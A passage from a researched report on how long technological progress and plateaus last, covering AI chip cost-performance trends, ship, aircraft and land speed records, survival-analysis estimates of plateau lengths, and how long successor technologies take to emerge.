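Epoch AI calculates performance from manufacturers' specifications, which real programs rarely reach. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, which makes these chips look cheaper than Nvidia's, whose prices include a large profit margin.

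Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, also from November 2026, finds slower growth over a longer period, with performance per dollar doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. The 32% figure compares generations of chips, while the 49% figure tracks what buyers bought, so the difference does not prove that progress has sped up. Even 49% a year, an exponential rate of 0.40, is well below the 0.74 that Nordhaus found for 1985 to 1995, although he priced whole computers and not just chips.

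AI developers found that neural networks work well with less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. This source of gains is nearly exhausted, because common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The 49% figure does not depend on these gains, because Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits each one uses.

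Measured growth still depends heavily on the metric. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The energy efficiency of computing has improved more slowly since 2000 than it did in the twentieth century. Koomey found that the number of calculations per unit of energy had doubled every 1.6 years since the first computers, but only every 2.6 years after 2000. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview also reports a 40% annual improvement but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean about 29% a year.

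Direct comparisons between chips support the slower rate. Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 (2020), a gain of roughly 32% a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain for leading chips at about tenfold in a decade, or 26% a year. The energy efficiency of AI chips has therefore improved at about the pace Koomey found for computers after 2000, even though AI chips are far more specialised.

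## Transport, where some plateaus found no successor

Long-term data on transport performance mostly track speed, because speed is easy to measure and people like to race. Shipping lines competed for the fastest Atlantic crossing from 1838, drivers for the land speed record from 1898 and pilots for the airspeed record from 1906. Progress on all three has stopped. Nobody has beaten the official airspeed record since 1976 or the land speed record since 1997, and airline passengers now cross the Atlantic at about half the speed that was possible in the late 1970s.

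The table gives ship speeds for westbound crossings, against the wind and the Gulf Stream. AI Impacts collected most of the figures for aircraft crossings from online sources and did not verify them. A knot is 1.15 miles per hour (mph).

| Record | Technology | Years of its records | First and last record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic crossing | Paddle steamer | 1838–1863 | 8 to 14.5 knots |
| | Screw steamer, piston engines | 1872–1903 | 14.5 to 23 knots |
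| | Screw steamer, turbines | 1907–1952 | 24 to 34.5 knots |
| | Piston aircraft | 1919–1945 | 106 to 288 knots |
| | Subsonic jet airliner | From 1958 | About 480 knots |
| | Supersonic jet | 1973–1974 | 1,035 to 1,569 knots |
| Airspeed | Propeller aircraft | 1906–1939 | 26 to 469 mph |
| | Jet aircraft | 1945–1976 | 606 to 2,193 mph |
| | Rocket aircraft (unofficial) | 1941–1967 | 624 to 4,519 mph |
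| Land speed | Electric car | 1898–1899 | 39 to 66 mph |
| | Steam car | 1902–1906 | 75 to 128 mph |
| | Piston-engined car | 1902–1947 | 76 to 394 mph |
| | Jet or rocket car | 1963–1997 | 407 to 763 mph |

### Sail against steam

The first Atlantic steamers were only slightly faster than the best sailing ships. In 1830 the sailing packet *Columbia* crossed eastwards in just under 16 days, and in 1838 the paddle steamer *Great Western* did it in under 15. Steam had a much larger advantage westbound, where a sailing ship could take eight weeks and the *Great Western* took about 15 days.

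Paddle wheels work poorly when a ship rolls, and they sit too deep when it leaves port full of coal and too high when it arrives almost empty. A screw propeller stays under water. By 1900 the piston engines that drove the screws were powerful enough to shake a ship badly, and in 1902 the German liner *Deutschland* lost part of her stern to vibration. Turbines ran more smoothly, and a turbine-driven liner took the Atlantic speed record in 1907.

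These changes added little speed. A ship pushes up bigger waves as it goes faster, so the power it needs rises with at least the cube of its speed. Between 1838 and 1952, the transatlantic speed record rose by only about 1.2% a year. The *Mauretania*'s record of 1909 stood for 20 years, partly because of the First World War. But the White Star Line had already stopped competing on speed, having concluded that passengers would accept an extra day at sea in exchange for comfort.

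Sailing ships also kept improving. In 1854 the clipper *Red Jacket* sailed from New York to Liverpool in 13 days, about three days faster than the *Columbia*. Top speeds rose little after that, but sailing ships kept getting cheaper to run for another half century. Builders moved from wood to iron and then steel, which allowed much larger hulls. They also fitted winches so that fewer sailors could handle the sails. The *Cutty Sark* of 1869 had roughly 35 tons per crew member, and the *Preussen* of 1902 had more than 100. Writers on innovation call the late improvement of a threatened technology the "sailing-ship effect". The name implies that competition from steam caused the improvement, which is doubtful, since larger hulls and smaller crews would have been profitable even without steamships.

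Steam took over one route at a time, because a steamship had to carry coal in space that could have held cargo. The weight of coal for a voyage is

coal = engine power × hours at sea × coal per horsepower-hour

Suppose a steamer can carry 3,000 tons of coal and cargo together, and needs 1,000 horsepower to travel at 10 knots. The table shows how much of that capacity the coal takes up. The shorter distance is roughly Liverpool to New York, and the longer one is Britain to Australia.

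| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | 3,000 nautical miles | 12,000 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single expansion, 1850s | 4 pounds | 18% | 71% |
| Compound, about 1870 | 2 pounds | 9% | 36% |
| Triple expansion, 1880s | 1.5 pounds | 7% | 27% |

A steamer could refuel on the way, but coal was expensive at distant ports, partly because sailing ships had to bring it there from Britain.

Steamers took over the Atlantic mail in the 1840s, with government subsidies, and most of the emigrant trade by the late 1860s. In 1866 the Liverpool shipowner Alfred Holt began sending steamers with compound engines to China. The Suez Canal opened three years later and shortened the journey by about a quarter, but sailing ships could not easily use it because of the winds in the Red Sea. The tea clippers lost their trade within about a decade, and some switched to carrying Australian wool. Sailing ships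 still carried Chilean nitrate in the early twentieth century, and the last few brought grain from Australia until 1949, 111 years after the *Great Western*'s first crossing.

Steamships made up about 10% of the tonnage on the British register in 1860, half by about 1883 and 90% by about 1910, a turnover time of about 50 years. Tonnage understates steam's share of the work, because steamers made more voyages. If a ton of steamship carried three times as much in a year as a ton of sailing ship, as a common rule of thumb holds, steam was doing most of the carrying by the mid-1870s.

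### From propellers to jets

Aircraft were faster than ships long before they replaced them. The bomber that made the first non-stop Atlantic flight in 1919 averaged 106 knots, four times the *Mauretania*'s record, but it carried only its two airmen. Liners dominated the route until jet airliners arrived in 1958, and the *United States*, the last liner to hold the speed record, sailed until 1969.

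Some engineers saw the limits of the propeller well before aircraft reached them. A propeller's tips travel forwards with the aircraft while they also go round, so they move through the air faster than the aircraft does:

tip speed = √(flight speed² + rotation speed²)

A propeller wastes more of the engine's power as its blade tips near the speed of sound, because shock waves form on the blades and increase drag. The tips of a propeller 3.3 metres across that turns 1,400 times a minute go round at about 242 metres a second. When the aircraft flies at 469 mph (210 metres a second), they move through the air at about 320 metres a second. The speed of sound is about 340 metres a second at sea level and 300 at an altitude of 10 km. The aircraft also needs about eight times the power to fly twice as fast.

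A jet engine has the opposite problem. It pushes out a thin stream of very fast gas, which wastes energy unless the aircraft is also moving fast. The share of the jet's mechanical power that goes into moving the aircraft is

propulsive efficiency = 2 ÷ (1 + exhaust speed ÷ flight speed)

With an exhaust speed of 600 metres a second, this efficiency is about 31% at 250 mph and 62% at 600 mph.

An engineer's view of jets therefore depended on how fast he expected aircraft to fly. In the early 1920s, Buckingham calculated for the US Army in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* that a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine at 250 mph, close to the record speed of the time. In 1928 Frank Whittle, a cadet in Britain's Royal Air Force, considered flight at 500 mph in the thin air of high altitudes, and in 1930 he patented a turbojet, a jet engine in which a turbine drives the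 air compressor. Whittle argued that piston engines had too many moving parts to become much more powerful, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*. Engineers at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and at MIT reviewed an American proposal for a jet engine and agreed that it would not work and would have no use if it did.

The historian Edward Constant called Whittle's insight a "presumptive anomaly", a prediction from science that a technology will fail under future conditions even though it still works well under present ones. Propeller aircraft still had plenty of room to improve in 1930. Their speed record rose by 31%, from 358 mph in 1929 to 469 mph in April 1939. The first jet aircraft, the German Heinkel He 178, flew four months later.

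Six years passed between the last official world speed record set by a propeller aircraft and the first set by a jet, but wartime secrecy created much of that gap. Propeller fighters also kept improving during the war, and the fastest factory-built one reached 494 mph. The successor gap was therefore close to zero, because researchers had started on the jet about a decade before the propeller reached its limit. Propeller aircraft improved very slowly after that, and the piston-engine record set in 2017 by a heavily modified wartime fighter, 532 mph, was only 13% above the 1939 record.

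AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the largest change of pace came well into the jet era. Records rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955 and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. In 1956 the British Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so once designers had the thin wings and powerful engines to get past that speed, they could reach much higher ones. In percentage terms, however, propeller aircraft improved faster, with their record growing at an exponential rate of about 0.09 a year, compared with about 0.04 for jets.

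Airlines took longer to switch to jets than air forces did. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, 22 years after Whittle's patent. In *Co-evolutionary and multi-level dynamics in transitions*, Geels (2018) traces the switch from 1930 to 1970 as a change in the whole aviation system.

### Racing cars and ordinary cars

AI Impacts finds three plateaus in the land speed record, beginning in 1909, 1939 and 1970 and lasting 12, 24 and 27 years. The first two each include a world war. Cars that raced in the 1920s and 1930s used large aircraft engines, many developed for war or air racing, so progress in land speed depended on progress in aircraft engines.

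The second plateau also had a physical cause. A car that drives its wheels can push forward only as hard as its tyres grip the ground, while drag rises with the square of its speed. A jet car gets its thrust from its exhaust, so its thrust does not depend on grip. In 1963 the American driver Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a turbojet car. AI Impacts (2019) calculates that the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 mph a year before 1964 to 164 mph a year through 1965.

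Turbojets had been powering aircraft for more than 20 years by then, so a lack of engines did not cause the delay. The rules were one obstacle. The governing body for car racing refused to recognise Breedlove's run because his car had three wheels and the engine did not drive any of them. It changed its position the following year.

The record still rose a little during these plateaus. John Cobb raised it by almost 7% in 1947, and Richard Noble by about 2% in 1983. The current record, 763 mph, dates from 1997, when Andy Green drove faster than sound. It has now stood for 29 years, longer than any of the three earlier plateaus. The most serious challenger, the British Bloodhound car, reached 628 mph in 2019 before the project stopped for lack of money.

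The change from horses to cars was much faster than the change from sail to steam. In 1986, Nebojsa Nakicenovic estimated its turnover time in the United States at about 12 years. Cars could use existing roads, whereas railways had needed new track, and working horses had to be replaced every few years anyway. Ford also cut the price of its Model T from $850 in 1908 to under $300 in the 1920s. The 12-year estimate is for road transport. Counting all working animals would give a much longer turnover time, because American farms still had millions of horses and mules in the 1940s.

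### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Jet airliners have cruised at about 80 to 85% of the speed of sound since around 1960. If they flew much faster, strong shock waves would form over the wings and drag would rise sharply. Swept-back wings raise the speed at which this happens but do not prevent it. *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)* describes fifty years of only incremental change in long-range airliners, which kept the same tube-shaped body, swept wings and mostly aluminium construction.

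In 1979 a VC10, a 1960s airliner, flew from New York to Scotland in 5 hours 1 minute. NPR (2020) reported that an airliner had flown from New York to London in under five hours, the first such flight recorded by the tracking service Flightradar24. The cause was a strong tailwind, not a faster aircraft.

In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown slightly faster than existing airliners, just below the speed of sound. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, and Boeing dropped it in 2002 in favour of the aircraft that became the 787. Airliners' fuel efficiency never reached a plateau, and new ones burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre in 2014 than in 1968. Airlines may now face pressure to fly more slowly. Robson (2025), in *Why your flight could take longer in the future*, reports a University of Cambridge estimate that flying about 15% slower would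 save 5 to 7% of fuel and add around 50 minutes to an Atlantic crossing.

Concorde, which carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound, showed that faster airliners are possible, but physics makes them expensive. At cruising speed, Concorde's wings produced about seven times as much lift as drag, compared with about 17 times for a Boeing 747, so it needed far more thrust for its weight. Many countries also banned supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, the loud bang that an aircraft's shock waves make on the ground. British Airways and Air France operated only 14 Concordes and retired the last in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000 and a fall in demand. No successor has carried paying passengers in the 23 years since.

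Heat sets another limit. Air warms up when a fast aircraft brings it to a stop, and its temperature in kelvin becomes approximately

T × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air and M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude, where T is about 217 K, this gives about 125°C at Concorde's speed, close to the most that its aluminium structure could stand for long. For the SR-71, the American spy plane that set the airspeed record of 2,193 mph in 1976, it gives more than 400°C. The SR-71 had a titanium structure, but its engines could not safely take in air much hotter than that.

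Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the end of the airspeed record to ramjets reaching their limit at about 3,500 km/h and to too little economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The claim about ramjets is inaccurate. A ramjet has no compressor and uses its forward motion to compress air, whereas the SR-71 used turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed. An uncrewed test vehicle with a true ramjet had already passed four times the speed of sound in the 1950s.

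The argument about demand is stronger. In 1967 the rocket-powered X-15 carried a pilot at 4,519 mph, and in 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at more than 6,700 mph with an air-breathing engine. Neither took off under its own power, and the X-43A's engine ran for only about ten seconds, so these flights do not prove that a practical aircraft could go that fast. But governments had little reason to find out, since satellites could photograph the same targets without risking a pilot.

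Several organisations are trying to bring back supersonic passenger flight. The American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025 and plans an airliner called Overture, which would carry 60 to 80 passengers at 1.7 times the speed of sound. NASA's X-59, which first flew in October 2025, has a long, thin shape that should reduce the sonic boom to a soft thump. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the American ban on supersonic flight over land and replace it with a noise limit. The repeal would open many more routes, but MiGFlug's *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85* argues that most travellers would still choose a cheap seven-hour crossing over a three-hour one at twice the price.

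## How long gains and plateaus last across many technologies

Records in many fields besides transport have stopped rising for decades and then started again. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts listed such pauses in eleven series of performance data. He counted 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20 years. He also counted 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21 years.

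Neither average can be used as a base rate as it stands, because Heninger picked the periods by eye and several were still running when the data ended. The series are also an unusual selection. Those for tractors, locomotives and steam power stations come from Sahal's 1981 book. The other eight come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which searched for sudden jumps in technology.

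### The two lists

The table rebuilds both lists from Heninger's dates. Lengths are in years, and a plus sign marks a period that was still running when the series ended.

| Metric | Years covered | Periods of progress | Plateaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor fuel efficiency | 1920–1970 | 20 | 30+ |
| Locomotive pulling force | 1904–1967 | 51 | 10+ |
| Steam power station efficiency | 1920–1970 | 13, 5, 12 | 5, 5, 10+ |
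| Highest altitude reached by a person | 1920–2023 | 15, 19 | 16, 53+ |
| Land speed | 1898–1997 | 11, 18, 7 | 12, 24, 27 |
| Height of tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 13, 11+ | 46 |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 78, 5+ | 27 |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 5, 20, 30+ | 5, 20 |
| Light intensity | 1936–2010 | 7, 16, 15+ | 17, 19 |
| Optical fibre capacity times distance | 1975–2000 | 10, 10+ | 5 |
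| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 37, 38+ | 45 |

The number and average length of the plateaus match Heninger's. There are 24 periods of progress, one more than he reports, and they average 19.4 years. He may have left out the 11-year period that starts in 2009 with the Burj Khalifa. It contains only one record, since the Burj Khalifa is still the world's tallest structure, according to The B1M.

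Altogether, the metrics were flat for about 45% of the years covered. Long-run average growth rates don't show these plateaus. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* finds that the maximum intensity of artificial light grew by an average of 190% a year from 1943 to 2008, but by Heninger's dates it was flat for 36 of those 65 years. Lasers raised it ten-billion-fold in the 16 years before the second of its two plateaus.

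Some of the plateaus are debatable. Particle accelerators kept improving, but more slowly. The record for tallest structure, which includes masts held up by cables, stalled between a television mast in North Dakota (1963) and the Burj Khalifa. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* shows that the record for buildings alone rose several times in those years, the last time with Taipei 101 in 2004.

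Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, are another doubtful case. Heninger dates their plateau from 1988 to 2015. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* dates the first superconductor above 130 kelvin (K) to 1993, and slides published by the National Academies list 164 K for a similar material under very high pressure, citing papers from 1993 and 1994. Starting the plateau in 1994 would shorten it from 27 years to 21. *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* (James, 2026) reports that the record at ordinary pressure, 133 K, stood for 33 years. It fell when Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) reported 151 K in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*.

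### Why progress stopped

Heninger mostly doesn't assign causes to particular plateaus. The possible causes he lists are exhausted designs, price changes, wartime shifts in research, physical limits, regulation and limits set by the surrounding system, as when track restricts a locomotive's size.

The Second World War is the easiest of these causes to check. Nine of the eleven series cover 1944, and six of them were flat that year. Nobody set a new manned altitude record between 1935 and 1951. Heninger guesses in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) that the war diverted research to more urgent work. Uncrewed rockets kept improving because armies wanted them, and the German V-2 reached 85 km in 1942 and about 175 km in 1944. But the war cannot explain why the altitude plateau began in 1935 or the bridge plateau in 1937.

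If the war prolonged all six plateaus, they partly reflect the same event, so the list gives less information than 18 independent plateaus would.

### Estimating a typical plateau when some have not ended

Four of the plateaus are censored, meaning the data show only their minimum lengths. Counting the tractor plateau as exactly 30 years, for example, makes plateaus look too short. Leaving it out does the same on average, because long plateaus are the most likely to outlast the data.

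The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958, and medical researchers use it for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. A censored case counts as evidence for as long as someone observed it and then drops out of the calculation. At each length where a plateau ended, the analyst calculates

share that continued = 1 − (number that ended ÷ number still under observation)

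and multiplies these shares together. Four of the 18 plateaus ended at five years, so 14 out of 18, or 78%, lasted longer. At ten years two plateaus dropped out because their records stopped, which left 12 under observation but did not change the 78%. One of those 12 ended at 12 years, so the share that lasted longer is 78% × 11/12, or 71%.

| Length in years | Under observation | Ended | Record stopped | Share lasting longer |
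|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 78% |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 78% |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 71% |
| 16 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 65% |
| 17 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 58% |
| 19 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 52% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 45% |
| 24 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 39% |
| 27 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 26% |
| 45 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 17% |
| 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9% |
| 53 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9% |

The share falls below half at 20 years, which is the estimated median. The raw median, calculated as if all 18 lengths were complete, is 18 years.

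One of the four censored cases, the locomotive plateau, is uncertain. Heninger gives its length as ten years from 1955, so it would have ended in 1965, two years before the data end. If so, the median is 19 years. Leaving out the two accelerator slowdowns raises the median to 24.

Later events help check the method. The American steam-station plateau, ten years long in Sahal's data, had lasted about 48 years by 2008 and was still continuing. The altitude plateau lasted until 6 April 2026, when the crew of Artemis II travelled farther from Earth than Apollo 13 had in 1970 (NASA, 2026). With both updates, the median is still 20 years. Adding the current stalls in land speed (since 1997) and structure height (since 2009) raises it to 24.

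Whether Artemis II ended the altitude plateau is a matter of judgement. It beat the old record by less than 2%, and Heninger counts 1939 to 1963 as a single land speed plateau even though John Cobb raised the record by 7% in 1947. By that standard, the altitude plateau has not ended.

### How long progress lasted

The same calculation works for the periods of progress, six of which were still running when their series ended.

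| Length in years | Under observation | Ended | Record stopped | Share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| 7 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 83% |
| 10 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 79% |
| 11 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 74% |
| 12 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 69% |
| 13 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 59% |
| 15 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 54% |
| 16 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 49% |
| 18 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 43% |
| 19 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 38% |
| 20 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 27% |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 27% |
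| 37 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 38 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 51 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 78 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The median is 16 years, compared with a raw median of 14. A few very long periods pull the average above the median.

Of all periods of progress, 59% lasted at least 15 years and 27% lasted at least 25 years, so 46% of those that reached 15 years continued for another decade. This last figure is the relevant one for forecasting a technology about 15 years into its run, such as deep learning.

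| Progress had already lasted | Periods observed to that age | Share that lasted at least ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 19 | 46% |
| 15 years | 12 | 46% |
| 20 years | 7 | 71% |

These shares are very uncertain. The usual 95% range for the 15-year figure is about 17% to 75%, and even that assumes the periods are independent. The rounding of dates also matters, because two periods ended at exactly 20 years. Counting only periods that went past each mark changes the three shares to 35%, 50% and 100%. The 71% is five periods out of seven, which is too small a sample to show that old technologies are safe from stalling.

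The longest of those five is also a poor example of fast progress. The superconducting record rose by about 0.4 K a year until 1986, when researchers discovered a new class of ceramic superconductors, and then by more than 50 K in about a year. Heninger's 78-year period combines a slow paradigm with the fast start of another, so his periods of progress are not always fast-gain periods as defined for a single paradigm.

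Some periods are also too short because the data start late. Steam turbines had been improving since 1884, but Sahal's series begins in 1920, so the first period lasted at least 13 years. The standard Kaplan–Meier calculation does not correct for this, because it requires a known start date for each period.

### Which periods get into the sample

Heninger was collecting examples of progress stopping, so he had no reason to include technologies that never stalled. Every series on his list has at least one plateau or marked slowdown. In Nordhaus's computing data, costs fell quickly from 1945 and were still doing so when the record ended in 2006. Adding that 61-year period of progress would by itself raise the 15-year share from 46% to 50%.

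Most of the series are also famous records, such as the tallest structure or the fastest car. Only a few organisations try to break them, so one cancelled programme can stop progress everywhere. AI Impacts was also searching for big jumps, which stand out most after long stalls, so its search favours series with long stalls. Of the 38 trends in its full set, 24 measured a single "feature", a desirable quality that falls well short of a technology's whole purpose. AI Impacts found jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress in 13 of the 16 product features and 4 of the 8 technical features, but in only 2 of the 6 trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for. Plateaus in more ordinary measures of performance may therefore be shorter.

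Neither list includes periods under five years. Such periods were probably common, so leaving them out would also bias both averages upward. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) studied 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, computer memory and car batteries. They recorded the best product on sale each year and counted any improvement, however small. Using a model, they estimated that the average wait between improvements was under five years for 13 of the 25 technologies. The average waits ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 for filament lamps.

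Flat stretches were common enough in these data to affect forecasts. When Sood and colleagues tried to predict the last five years of each record, assuming no improvement gave a smaller typical error than fitting an exponential or any of three kinds of S-curve. In the comparison that used past performance alone, only their own model, which alternates between waits and jumps, did better than assuming no improvement.

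The last bias appears when someone picks a date instead of a period. A 50-year plateau covers ten times as many dates as a five-year one, so a random date is ten times as likely to fall in it. The average length of the plateau around a random date is

sum of (length²) ÷ sum of lengths

For Heninger's plateaus, this gives 31 years, compared with an average of 21. For his periods of progress, it gives 34 years, compared with an average of 19. The bias affects the data at the edges of each series, because an arbitrary first or last year is more likely to fall in a long period. But the edge also cuts that period short, so the net effect on the averages is unclear.

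### Comparison with lamps, engines, computers and vehicles

Periods of fast gains in the individual histories are mostly longer than Heninger's 20-year average. They average roughly 34 years for the eight light sources that improved measurably, and 40 years for steam engines, even when their history is divided into six designs. Airspeed records rose for 33 years with propellers and 31 with jets. Vacuum tubes and separate transistors are closer to Heninger's average, at 19 and 23 years, but those figures measure how long computer makers used them, and neither had stalled when its successor arrived.

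Much of the difference comes from interruptions. Large power-station turbines improved quickly for 48 years, from 1912 to 1960. Heninger's series starts in 1920 and has two five-year pauses, so the same paradigm appears as three periods of 13, 5 and 12 years. Sood and Tellis's first S-shaped stretches were shorter than their full records for the same reason. Heninger's table is therefore better for estimating when progress will next pause than when a paradigm will run out.

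His average plateau of 21 years is closer to those in the other histories. Filament lamps had been on a plateau for 18 years when fluorescent tubes arrived. The best steam engines hardly improved for 30 or 40 years from the 1840s, and the best power stations hardly improved for about 25 years after 1960. Computing is the exception, because the cost of a calculation has had no comparable plateau since 1945.

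## How long the wait for a successor has been

The length of a wait depends on where researchers start counting, and they have used several different starting points. A 20-year plateau does not mean that the next technology took 20 years to develop. Researchers were working on LEDs, for example, decades before fluorescent tubes stalled.

### Successors that came early, late or not at all

Many successors were already improving before the old technology stalled. Filament lamps and gas mantles improved side by side, and Parsons's turbine gained on triple-expansion engines while those engines were still improving. Some computers used transistors while others still used vacuum tubes. Whittle patented his jet engine nine years before a propeller aircraft last set the official speed record.

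Other successors arrived after years in which the best performance barely improved. The fluorescent tube came 18 years after the filament bulb's fast gains ended, and the Cornish engine came nearly two decades after Watt's last gains. Electronic computers came after decades in which the cost of a calculation barely fell, and jet cars came 16 years after John Cobb's last land speed record.

Some technologies still have no successor. No supersonic airliner has replaced Concorde in the 23 years since it retired, and no aircraft has beaten the official airspeed record set in 1976. The histories of lighting and engines contain no such plateau, probably because people kept buying more light and power, whereas few would pay for more speed. A successor could still appear, so these waits are censored durations, meaning that only their minimum length is known.

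An early successor does not guarantee continuous progress, because it may need years to catch up, as combined-cycle plants did. If both technologies improve at steady exponential rates, the time until the newer one takes the lead is

years to crossover = ln(old performance ÷ new performance) ÷ (new rate − old rate)

Around 2002, white LEDs gave about 25 lumens per watt and were improving at a rate of 0.12 a year, while the best fluorescent tubes had stopped improving at about 100. The formula gives a wait of nearly 12 years, but the actual wait was about eight.

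### From first demonstration to first lead

Sood and Tellis found an average gestation time of 15.1 years, with averages of 9.7 years for computer memory and 22.7 for data transmission. Successors that overtook an older technology took an average of 6.3 years to first do so. That figure leaves out successors that never took the lead, so it is too optimistic for a new technology whose fate is still unknown. The 15.1-year and 6.3-year averages pool technologies from different decades, which would hide any change over time.

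Gestation time, measured from first demonstration to sale, depends heavily on which demonstration is counted as the first. The carbon filament took one year and the fluorescent tube took four. The white LED took three years if counted from the first bright blue LED, or 34 years if counted from the first visible red one.

Other studies give longer waits. Bento and Wilson cite research by Agarwal and Bayus in which 30 products in the United States took an average of 30 years to get from invention to commercial launch and another 14 before sales took off. According to the website Resilience, Gross and colleagues found that nuclear power, gas turbines, solar cells and wind turbines needed an average of 43 years to become well established, and even then they did not dominate.

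| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sood and Tellis | Patent or first demonstration | First commercial product | 15.1 years |
| Sood and Tellis | First commercial product | First lead over an older technology | 6.3 years, where this happened |
| Agarwal and Bayus | Invention | Commercial launch | 30 years |
| Agarwal and Bayus | Commercial launch | Sales take off | 14 years |
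| Bento and Wilson | First product in a continuing series | 2.5% of potential users | 22 years |
| Gross and colleagues, four power technologies | Invention | Widespread commercial use | 43 years |

Bento and Wilson compared several ways of dating the start and end of a formative phase to reach their 22-year average. For the start, they considered the first prototype, the first use outside a laboratory and the first product that led to a continuing series. They chose the last because it marks the beginning of regular production and because they could date it for 15 of their 16 technologies. For the end, they considered the year when the number of manufacturers peaked, the year when costs fell fastest and several measures of production. They settled on the point when a technology reached 2.5% of its potential users, because the sociologist Everett Rogers had used that threshold to separate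 the first, risk-taking buyers from everyone else.

For cars, this rule gives a formative phase of 23 years, from Karl Benz's car of 1888 to 1911, when cars reached 2.5% of their potential market in the United States. With the earliest and latest defensible dates, the phase lasts 82 years, from a steam vehicle of 1873 to 1955, when the combined power of all the cars ever built passed a tenth of its eventual level.

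The three technologies that emerged around the Second World War had short formative phases: four years for fluid catalytic cracking, seven for jet aircraft and 13 for nuclear power. Bento and Wilson credit military customers who cared little about price and the sharing of intellectual property.

Their start dates may be another reason. Jets are counted from 1952, when the Comet entered service, to 1959, and nuclear power from 1954 to 1967. Both counts start well after the war, when governments had already paid for years of development. Counting from the first jet flight in 1939 would make the figure for jets 20 years instead of seven. The four-year figure for catalytic cracking is also hard to compare with the rest, because Bento and Wilson lacked data for their usual start and end points and had to use others.

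They also found that technologies that fit easily into existing systems had shorter formative phases. Wind turbines, for example, could feed the existing electricity grid. Five such technologies averaged 17 years, while six that needed new infrastructure or new habits averaged 31. But most of this difference comes from the stationary steam engine, which took 85 years. Without it, the slower group averages about 20.

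### How long inventions lag behind what is possible

All these measurements start with an invention or a product, but there is also an earlier wait, between a technology becoming possible and somebody inventing it. Brian Potter, who publishes the newsletter Construction Physics, studied this wait with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), he went systematically through a wide range of inventions and asked whether each could have come earlier. Most could not, which means that useful technologies usually appear soon after they become possible. The aeroplane, for example, was not possible until there was an engine with enough power for its weight.

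Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, treats invention as a search through every possible arrangement of parts, materials and natural effects. The economist Matt Clancy counted 272 named equations on Wikipedia that describe regularities in nature. If a technology can either use or ignore each one, there are 2²⁷² combinations, more than some estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could try them all, but each bit of information halves the number of remaining possibilities.

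Would-be aviators already knew from physics and from birds that they needed wings, propulsion and a means of control. Potter thinks the Wright brothers succeeded first largely because they were better than their rivals at gathering the missing information. Such information gathering may be why the last wait is often short, since inventors have already ruled out most of the designs that don't work by the time the final missing part appears.

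It is hard to date when an invention became possible. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* sets two conditions for an invention to appear: it must be technically possible, and there must be a market for it. These conditions can be met at very different times. The triode, a vacuum tube that can work as a switch, dates from 1906, and the American computer ENIAC from 1945. Counting all of those almost 40 years as delay would ignore that ENIAC needed about 18,000 tubes to work together without constant failures, and that its first customer was an army that needed artillery tables in wartime.

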